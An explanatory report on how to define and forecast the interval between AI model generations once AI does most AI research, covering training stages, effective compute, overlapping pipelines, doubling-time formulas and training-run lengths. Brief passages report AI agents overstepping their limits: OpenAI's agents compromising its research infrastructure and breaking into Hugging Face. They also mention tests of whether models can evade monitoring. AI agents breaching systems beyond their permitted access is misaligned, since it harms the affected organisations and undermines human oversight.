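# How often new AI model generations could appear once AI does most AI research

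## How AI models are built, and what automating the research would change

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, build and test other AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, now give a growing share of it to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a timetable for creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters often expect AI progress to speed up as a result, and their forecasts tend to state or imply how soon each AI system would be replaced by a stronger one it had helped build. Judging these estimates requires knowing what happens between the first idea for a model and the day it is put to use.

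### From experiment to release

Most frontier models are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (the weights) rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Work on a new model begins with experiments on models far smaller than the planned product. To test a different network layout, for example, a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it, then compares the two. According to OpenAI's description of its own research, getting from such comparisons to a better product also requires people to write the tests that judge improvements, build the infrastructure to try them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the successful ideas in a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

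Training a full-sized model to test every idea would be too expensive, so developers use small experiments to predict large results. They measure how performance improves as small models grow, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the measurements, and use it to estimate what the same recipe should achieve at full size. They use these curves to choose the design, including how large to make the network and how much text to train it on. The curves can mislead, and Tom Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Mixture of experts, a layout in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵, so a team that tested it only at the smaller size could easily reject it.

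Once the team has settled the design, pretraining begins. Large numbers of chips process an enormous body of text, and the network predicts each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the next batch slightly better. Developers track the average error, called the loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. He adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current training runs can last three months or more.

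A raw pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training teaches it to do useful tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Coding and mathematics suit this method well because software can do the marking. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to write code, solve science problems, and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A developer can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that such improvements take much less time than training a new leading model. A company can therefore release a clearly better system without pretraining a new one, which makes generations hard to count.

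Testing is nominally the next stage, but in practice it runs alongside training. Developers check what the model can do, whether it follows instructions, and whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A bad finding can stop work at an earlier stage. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

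An AI company's staff normally get a model before the public does, and companies seldom announce what they are using internally. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identified three unreleased Anthropic models in charts that the company published in December 2026. The models dated from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. A model can start helping to develop its successor as soon as the company's researchers have it, even if the company never releases it.

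### Effective compute

A training run becomes more productive with more computation or with better methods that get more out of each unit of it. Researchers usually call computation "compute", and they combine the two factors into one quantity, effective compute, by multiplying the amount of training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips and in the same period finds training methods three times as efficient, so that reaching a given level of ability takes a third of the compute it used to. Its effective compute has grown sixfold, so a model trained on the doubled stock with the new methods should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the original number of chips.

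The methods account for much of this. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every four and a half months. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. 机器之心 presented this as a surprise to an industry that had tended to guess higher.

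Davidson and two co-authors estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently produced one "GPT-sized" jump in ability, comparable to the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. That rise is about ten doublings, which would take a little under four years at four and a half months each, without any new chips. Much of the debate over automated research is about how much AI labour could shorten that time.

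No single effective-compute multiplier can describe the gain from a method whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, as the mixture-of-experts example shows. Such a method may be three times as efficient at one size but not at another. The forecasts still use effective compute as their common unit, but it works best for comparing runs of similar size.

### From Good's argument to today's loop

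The idea that machines might take over their own improvement predates all of this technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and called the result an intelligence explosion. On this view, ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

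In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good's argument gives the order of events but not their timing, so it would hold equally well if every step took a decade.

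Today's version also starts earlier than Good's, which began with a machine that beats people at everything. An AI system that does part of the research already shortens part of the work. Ord uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the research to AI doing all of it. The systems are agents, meaning language models that can operate a computer and work on a task over many steps. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and propose what to try next.

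Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the estimate runs from 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. It assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be wrong.

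A headcount of this kind overstates AI's contribution in another way too. Chan and colleagues concede that any number of mediocre researchers might fail to replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also points out that researchers can't tell good ideas from bad without chips to test them on, and that the chips have no worthwhile experiments to run unless researchers design them. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. On that formula, ten times the labour with the same chips yields about three and a half times the progress. The exponents are open to dispute, but it is much harder to dispute that extra workers help less when they share a fixed supply of experiments.

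Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Choosing what to work on has been automated least. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

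### Why the short forecasts rest on software

AI could also improve itself through hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and post-training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC to make each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories to produce more chips.

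The loops differ greatly in how long an improvement takes to produce a more capable AI system. Davidson and colleagues estimate about three months for software, mostly to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year, judging by how fast NVIDIA's AI chip sales have been doubling. New factories take years. Ord gives a wider range, from seconds for changes to a scaffold (the ordinary software that gives a model instructions and tools) to decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology.

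AI will also probably take over the software loop first, because the work happens entirely on computers. AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves and watch their own staff doing it. Chip design depends more on the know-how of specialists at other firms, and chip production needs advanced robots, which have been slow to arrive.

So forecasts in which new AI systems follow one another within months, or faster, nearly always rely on the software loop and assume that the stock of chips grows slowly or not at all. Researchers call accelerating progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion. Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which is the main subject of the mathematical models. Hardware still matters because chips run both the experiments and the agents, but a factory that opens in three years cannot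 shorten the wait for the next generation.

Ord doubts that the very fast loops, which skip training, can take AI very far. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the gains soon run out because the model inside stays the same. Most large improvements require training, which takes time however many human or AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the factors that could slow an intelligence explosion, but report no direct evidence of how much they would slow it.

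Faster progress need not mean shorter intervals between models, though much of the debate confuses the two. A company with ten times the research capacity might release new models ten times as often, or it might keep its old schedule and make each model a much bigger improvement on the last. Both would be rapid progress, but they would be very different for anyone trying to test or prepare for the next model. The question here is how many weeks or months would separate one model from the next if AI did most of the research.

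## What counts as a new generation

In one year, a developer may complete a single large pretraining run, release half a dozen named models, and every few weeks change the system its own researchers use. People call each of these events a new generation. They use at least five definitions of the term, usually without stating them. Depending on the definition, the average interval between generations in the same year can be anywhere from a couple of months to a full year.

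### A new pretraining run

By one definition, a new generation starts whenever a developer pretrains a network from scratch. Forethought uses the term this way in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether the time spent retraining would hold back automated research. Such a run is expensive and takes months, so the company's own staff would almost certainly know about it. When the note came out in March 2025, a leading training run lasted about three months, and frontier models were released one to two years apart.

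Counting training runs misses the improvement that happens between them, which can be large. Forethought lists better prompts, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model among the gains that need no retraining. OpenAI's history suggests that gains of this general kind can sustain a company's progress for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in those figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The figures don't show how many runs there were, because OpenAI may have pretrained several networks of similar quality in that time, but they suggest that counting runs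 would have been a poor guide to how fast its products improved.

A developer can also resume pretraining an old network, feeding it more text months after the first run ended. Outsiders then struggle to tell an old network from a new one. In a LessWrong thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses, largely from a published chart of losses, that Claude Fable 5.2 is the earlier Fable 5.0 with extra pretraining and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably benefits from newer pretraining methods. If he is right, Opus 5.5 may begin a new generation, but Fable 5.2 does not.

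### A new name or version number

The interval between named releases is the easiest of these quantities to measure because release dates are public. It is also what most people mean when they say that new models are coming out faster.

Model names follow no common rule. 机器之心 describes four Claude models that entered post-training as one batch: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the lowest version number but is the strongest of the four. The amount of progress between one name and the next also varies. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, that model contained more progress than Anthropic would normally make in half a year, and arrived after two months. Forecasters also make up names, such as Agent-1 and Agent-2 in the scenario AI 2027, and readers have to work out what kind of step each number stands for.

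### A fixed gain in capability

A third approach is to count a new generation each time the best available system improves by a set amount, however the developer achieved it. One such definition is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, which Davidson and his co-authors equate with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This approach allows comparisons between companies with different practices, provided they agree on how to measure improvement.

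Kaplan's paper of December 2026 is largely about which ruler to use. Pachocki had proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is a way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and argued that loss alone would mislead, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures that 机器之心 reproduces from the paper make the point well:

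| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Counting generations by loss, where lower is better, would put GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the same generation, even though the strongest scores 22 points higher than the weakest. It would also put GPT-4.5 in a later generation than o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

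Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, since it is available before reinforcement learning starts, and add three other kinds of measurement: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score is the natural measure for defining generations. Kaplan's example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Anthropic runs an internal version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then fits these numbers to the published results. This places models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The method does not rely on any assumption about how capability grows with time or training compute.

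Equal steps on such a scale may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scores depends on the assumptions of the underlying model. The choice of measure can also greatly change the apparent pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a generation were a drop of 0.022, it would have taken a year at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index show no comparable jump. Progress on that index had a smaller acceleration earlier, of 90% from April 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities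 progress has sped up*, which nearly halved the time needed for a fixed gain.

What counts as a new generation also depends on the size of the step required. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Fable 5.1 falls 0.3 points short of a new generation if the step is five points, but both later models qualify if it is four.

Raw training compute would be a worse measure than any of these. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations even counting post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN reports. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Capability could then rise through several generations while training runs stayed the same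 size.

### A completed turn of the loop

For automated research, the most direct way to define a generation is by descent. A generation is complete when one system has helped to build a better one and the better one has taken over the research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to those it causes.

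In this report, a model counts as a new generation if it is used in the research that produces later models. An unreleased model can contribute to many later models this way. A model that sells well doesn't count if the company's researchers never use it.

Ord's examples of loops include making pretraining more efficient, having a model fine-tune its own weights (adjust them with some further training), and having it rewrite its own scaffold. These loops run at very different speeds, and a company may run several of them at once, so giving a company a single generation time is a simplification. Ord accepts that some loops have no clearly separate generations.

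It is also unclear how much an AI must contribute to a new model to count as having built its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the extent to which AI, rather than people, builds the next version of itself. This measure is a percentage, and no clear threshold separates a tool that speeds up some programming from a system that builds its successor. Counts of past generations in this sense are therefore imprecise, but they should become more precise as AI does more of the work.

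AI could start building smarter AI without any new pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training on today's pretrained models could produce a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than its best human researchers. They expect that this system could most likely build smarter ones. If that happened, a count of pretraining runs would show no new generation leading up to the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that matters more to these forecasts than almost any other.

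### A new model in law

Legislators writing rules for each new model have also had to decide what counts as new. *California SB 53* (2025), signed into law that September, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a "new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

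The test under SB-53 has three parts. First, the model must be a frontier model, which the act defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Second, it must be new or substantially modified, though the act does not define "substantially". Third, the developer must be deploying it. The report is due before the developer makes the model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025).

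Because the total includes post-training, a model can become a frontier model years after its pretraining ended. Capable models that stay below the threshold have turned out to be a more pressing problem. A Claude model that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the act, so its release triggers no report under this rule, however capable it is. McCandlish of Anthropic drew attention to this gap in December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that because the rules relied on the threshold alone, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

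Models that stay inside the company never meet the deployment condition, but the act still addresses them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that developers' published safety frameworks must cover the internal use of frontier models, and that developers must regularly submit summaries of their internal risk assessments. These summaries are due on a schedule, regardless of how many new models the company has built since the last one.

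The European Commission defined the boundary differently in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties for the result if, as a rough test, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a developer working on its own models, the European test is therefore close to a count of pretraining runs, whereas the Californian wording can count a heavily retrained point release separately.

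### One invented year, counted five ways

The differences between the definitions are clearest in awkward cases, most of which could occur in a single year at an imaginary company. Its researchers start using Model 4 on 1 January. Model 4 scores 100 on a capability index, and the company counts a gain of seven points, the gap between Model 3 and Model 4, as one generation of capability.

In February the company releases Model 4.1, which is Model 4's pretrained network with new post-training. Model 4 wrote many of the training problems, and the researchers switch to the new version, which completes the loop once. In April Model 4.1 writes itself a better scaffold. Its weights don't change, but the researchers now have a more useful assistant, so the loop is completed a second time. The whole system scores two points higher than before, although the model tested alone would show no improvement.

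Model 5, the product of a new pretraining run, follows in June. It is a new generation by every definition except California's, because its training took only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. In July the company releases Model 5 Mini, a small older network trained to imitate Model 5's answers (a technique called distillation). It is cheaper and weaker than Model 5, and the researchers have no use for it. If they had run it in enormous numbers, it might have counted as a turn of the loop, since a cheaper model can add as much research as a more capable one.

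In August, the company uses heavy reinforcement learning to turn Model 5 into Model 5.1. This brings the total training compute to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and triggers California's reporting duty for the first time that year. Model 5.1 is better mainly at office work, so the researchers keep using Model 5. In October they switch to Model X, a new and much stronger network that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that the company never releases. In December the company gives Model 5.1 a light round of extra post-training and sells the result as Model 5.2. Whether that is a substantial modification is legally debatable.

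| Month | System | Index | New pretraining run | New name | Seven-point gain | Turn of the loop | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Model 4.1 | 103 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| April | Model 4.1, better scaffold | 105 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| June | Model 5 | 110 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| July | Model 5 Mini | 102 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| August | Model 5.1 | 114 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
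| October | Model X | 121 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| December | Model 5.2 | 117 | no | yes | no | no | arguable |
| **Generations** | | | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| **Average interval** | | | 6 months | 2.4 months | 4 months | 3 months | 12 or 6 months |

Each average is twelve months divided by the number of generations, and small changes to a definition can change it a lot. If only whole version numbers count as names, the year has one generation, Model 5. If the capability step is five points instead of seven, the year has four generations, two of which arrive together in October because Model X passes both 115 and 120. An outsider who sees only released models would find two seven-point gains instead of three and would estimate the interval at six months.

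Suppose the company also runs an autocomplete model that learns from its users and changes its weights every night. Counting each set of weights as a model would add 365 generations to the year, while counting names or pretraining runs would add none. The model's score might pass a seven-point mark one night, even though that night's update was no bigger than any other. The Californian test is also hard to apply, because no single update is substantial and the act gives no rule for adding up small changes in behaviour. The loop turns only if the model contributes to its own next update. Absorbing corrections from users does not count, but if the model designs its own training, the generation time could be one day.

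### Matching the definition to the question

For someone who has to examine each new system before people rely on it, the safest trigger is any change to the weights or scaffold of a system in use, inside or outside the company. A capability gain comes too late, because the score isn't known until the examination is over. Pretraining loss is known early but doesn't reflect what post-training will add. In the invented year, examining after every such change would mean seven examinations, about one every seven weeks, plus some rule for the nightly updates. An examiner who went by pretraining runs would do only two examinations and miss the model that first crossed California's threshold.

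Counting generations by pretraining run is best for questions about chips and schedules, such as how long a company must use its largest cluster to train a new network. Counting by model name suits questions about customers and competitors, because they can respond only to models that are on sale.

How fast capability compounds depends on two quantities, the length of each turn of the loop and the gain per turn. Ord relates them through the doubling time. If one turn takes time T and raises capability from A₀ to A₁, then

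doubling time = T ÷ log₂(A₁ / A₀).

A four-month turn that doubles capability and a two-month turn that multiplies it by about 1.41 both give a doubling time of four months, but in the second case the researchers hand their work to a new system twice as often. Doubling time is the better guide to how capable AI will be by a given date, but a forecaster needs T to estimate how soon each system will be replaced by one it helped to build. Ord also shows that T limits how explosive the growth can become.

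## How the stages add up when they overlap

The time from the day an AI system starts research to the day its improved successor takes over has four stages. The first system does research, and the company then trains, tests and deploys the successor. The lead time is the last three stages, counted from the day the company finalizes the successor's design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work by kind, into research and engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training). Dividing it by time is more useful for calculating the intervals between generations, because only some stages have to wait for others.

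Another invented company pretrains each model for three months, post-trains it for three, tests it for two, and then takes one month to move its researchers to the new model. It releases that model to the public the day the move is complete, so its lead time is nine months. Real durations vary widely with the size of the training run and how long a finished model waits.

### One model at a time, or several

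If the company works on one model at a time, the durations add up. With three months of research before each design, it releases a model and completes the loop once every twelve months. Forethought assumes this serial process in its note on retraining, but acknowledges that software research continues during training.

Working this way leaves the pretraining chips idle for most of the year. The company could start pretraining the next model as soon as the last one moves on to post-training, provided it has separate chips and staff for the later stages. It would then start a model every three months and, once the first was finished, release them at the same rate. The time between releases is set by the longest stage, although each model still takes the combined length of all the stages to finish.

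| Model | Design fixed (month) | Pretraining ends | Post-training ends | In use | Newest of these models in use at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | none |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | none |
| C | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | none |
| D | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | A |
| E | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | B |
| F | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | C |
| G | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | D |

Model A reaches the researchers at month 9, when the company has already fixed the designs of B and C. The first model A can help to shape from the start is D, which comes into use at month 18. D can do the same for G, which comes into use at month 27. From month 9 through month 27, the company releases seven models but completes the loop only twice, taking nine months each time. B can also contribute to later designs, but that does not shorten the chain from A to G.

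Nine months is the minimum here, because it assumes that A's ideas go into D's design on the day A arrives. If A needs a month of research first, its ideas come too late for D and have to wait for E, so the turn takes twelve months. If the company started a model every month instead, A's ideas could go into a design fixed at month 10, and the turn would take ten months. More frequent starts therefore shorten the generation time somewhat, by reducing the wait for the next design, but they can't bring it below the lead time.

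The number of models in development at once equals the lead time divided by the release interval. That number is three in the table and would be nine with monthly releases. On a fixed stock of chips, each of nine models would get a smaller share than each of three, so it would have to be smaller or take longer to train.

Speeding up a stage can affect the lead time and the release interval differently. If the company cuts testing from two months to one, the lead time falls to eight months, but the release interval stays at three because pretraining and post-training still take three months each. If it instead halves pretraining and post-training, the lead time falls to six months and the release interval to two, because two-month testing is then the slowest stage.

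For the same reasons, outsiders can't work out a generation time from a list of release dates. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credits recursive self-improvement for the faster releases. AI may well have sped up work on all four models, but the launch dates don't show whether any of them helped build another.

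*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same lag into a continuous model of AI research. In its equation, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current state of the art, while the strength of the AI workforce depends on the state of the art a fixed time earlier, because an idea improves the workforce only after deployment. At the invented company, the newest model the researchers can use always has a design between nine and twelve months old, even though they keep finding better methods.

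### Joining a run already under way

A new model can help develop models that have already been designed. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses agents in training, evaluating and securing future models, and all of that work comes after the design.

When A comes into use at month 9, C has just finished pretraining. A can write practice problems for C's post-training and grade C's attempts, and C comes into use at month 15. C can then do the same for E, which finishes pretraining that month and comes into use at month 21. This loop takes six months: three for post-training, two for testing and one for the changeover. At month 9, B has only testing left, so A can do much less to improve it.

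A joins the work on C too late to change its network layout or pretraining text, which the company chose months earlier. A's ideas about those have to wait for D. In effect, the company has a nine-month loop that can improve everything and a six-month loop that mainly improves post-training. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far developers can avoid long training runs by repeating post-training. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, and considers those for pretraining and reinforcement learning the most worth reporting.

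### Shorter intervals or larger steps

The six-month loop turns more often but may gain less per turn. Ord's doubling time accounts for both by dividing the generation time by log₂ of the capability ratio between generations. If each nine-month turn quadruples capability, the doubling time is 9 / log₂ 4 = 4.5 months. To match that on its own, the six-month loop would have to multiply capability by about 2.5 per turn. If it only doubled capability each turn, the doubling time would be six months, and progress would be slower despite the more frequent turns. The formula requires a quantity whose ratios are meaningful, such as effective compute. It does not work with points on a capability index, where a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

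Now suppose that progress becomes twice as fast, so that the doubling time falls to 2.25 months. Many combinations of interval and step would produce that:

| Case | Generation time | Capability ratio per generation | Doubling time | Total growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 9 months | 4 | 4.5 months | 16 times |
| Doubled pace, interval halved | 4.5 months | 4 | 2.25 months | 256 times |
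| Doubled pace, same interval | 9 months | 16 | 2.25 months | 256 times |
| Doubled pace, small steps | 2.25 months | 2 | 2.25 months | 256 times |
| Doubled pace, longer interval | 18 months | 256 | 2.25 months | 256 times |

In the last row, generations come half as often as before, although progress is twice as fast. The difference between these rows matters for safety. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. No one could tell from the doubling time alone whether to expect such jumps.

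Progress can accelerate even if the interval between generations stays the same. If successive generations each take nine months and multiply capability by 4, 8 and 16, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 3 and then to 2.25. Ord compares this kind of feedback loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A stronger amplifier would raise the volume more at each step, but each step would take just as long.

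Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with different mathematics. In the model, an improvement in AI makes research more productive only after a delay for evaluation, integration, training and deployment. More research effort makes an improvement compound faster, but only up to a growth rate of ln R ÷ delay. At that limit, R is how many times larger the improvement has become after one trip round this loop, allowing for research getting harder. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore delay ÷ log₂ R, which has the same form as Ord's formula. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year (Burtsev's illustrative value), an improvement cannot double more than once every six months, however much research the company does. To go faster, the company would need a shorter delay or a larger gain per trip.

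The delay also depends on where the loop runs. Burtsev assumes 0.3 years for laboratories with fast internal development cycles and a full year for rival blocs that have to reproduce and absorb each other's advances. These figures are not measured, but it makes sense that a loop would take longer when it passes through several organisations than when it stays inside one company.

### Why a pace multiplier does not give an interval

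Forecasts often state their conclusions as a pace multiplier. At a tenfold pace, for example, Chan and colleagues say a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The multiplier measures the rate of progress, though readers can easily mistake it for a new model every five weeks.

Ord gives the simplest case in which a multiplier does determine the interval. AI might make the whole process run ten times as fast along the curve it would have followed without AI's help. Every stage would then shrink by the same factor, and the invented company's nine-month turn would take about 27 days. But training and testing may not speed up as much as research does. If the lead time stayed at nine months, a tenfold pace would require twenty doublings in each generation, a millionfold gain. The company could still release a model every three months, each about a hundred times as capable as the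 last. AI researchers whose own designs are nine months old may be unable to achieve gains that large, in which case progress would not reach the tenfold pace.

Even at today's pace, the interval between improvements depends on how large an improvement is counted. Li and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. To keep up that pace, improvements of 1% would have to arrive about every two days, and tenfold improvements about every 15 months. "Doubling time" also becomes ambiguous once progress accelerates. In the smooth version of their model, a starting rate equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months produces the first doubling after 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way.

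Claude Mythos Preview brought more than half a year's usual progress after only two months, so faster measured progress appeared as a larger step. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a published graph that it scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6. Faster research could explain the jump, but so could model size. Mythos Preview apparently belonged to a new class of larger models, and Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored close to the old trend. A bigger training run can produce one large step without shortening the loop or making the next step equally large.

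The effect of a multiplier also depends on whether it applies to researchers' speed or to overall AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which would mean about a fortyfold gain if its staff were already four times as productive. On Redwood Research's guess, making the invented company's researchers five times as fast would cut its doubling time from 4.5 months to 2.25. Its generation time would fall from nine months to 4.5 if each model were still four times as capable as the one before, but would stay at nine months if the company used the faster research to make each model sixteen times as capable.

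## How long a frontier training run lasts, and why

The invented company's three months of pretraining is close to what real developers have disclosed. Epoch AI has collected training times for notable AI models since 2010. The table below lists some of the largest language models in that collection and two smaller ones, Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0, that took unusually long to train.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (operations) | Training time (days) |
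|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
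| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

The largest training runs grew from about two weeks in 2020 to about three months in 2023, then stopped getting longer. Grok 3 used nearly 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days, so the extra computation must have come from more or faster chips.

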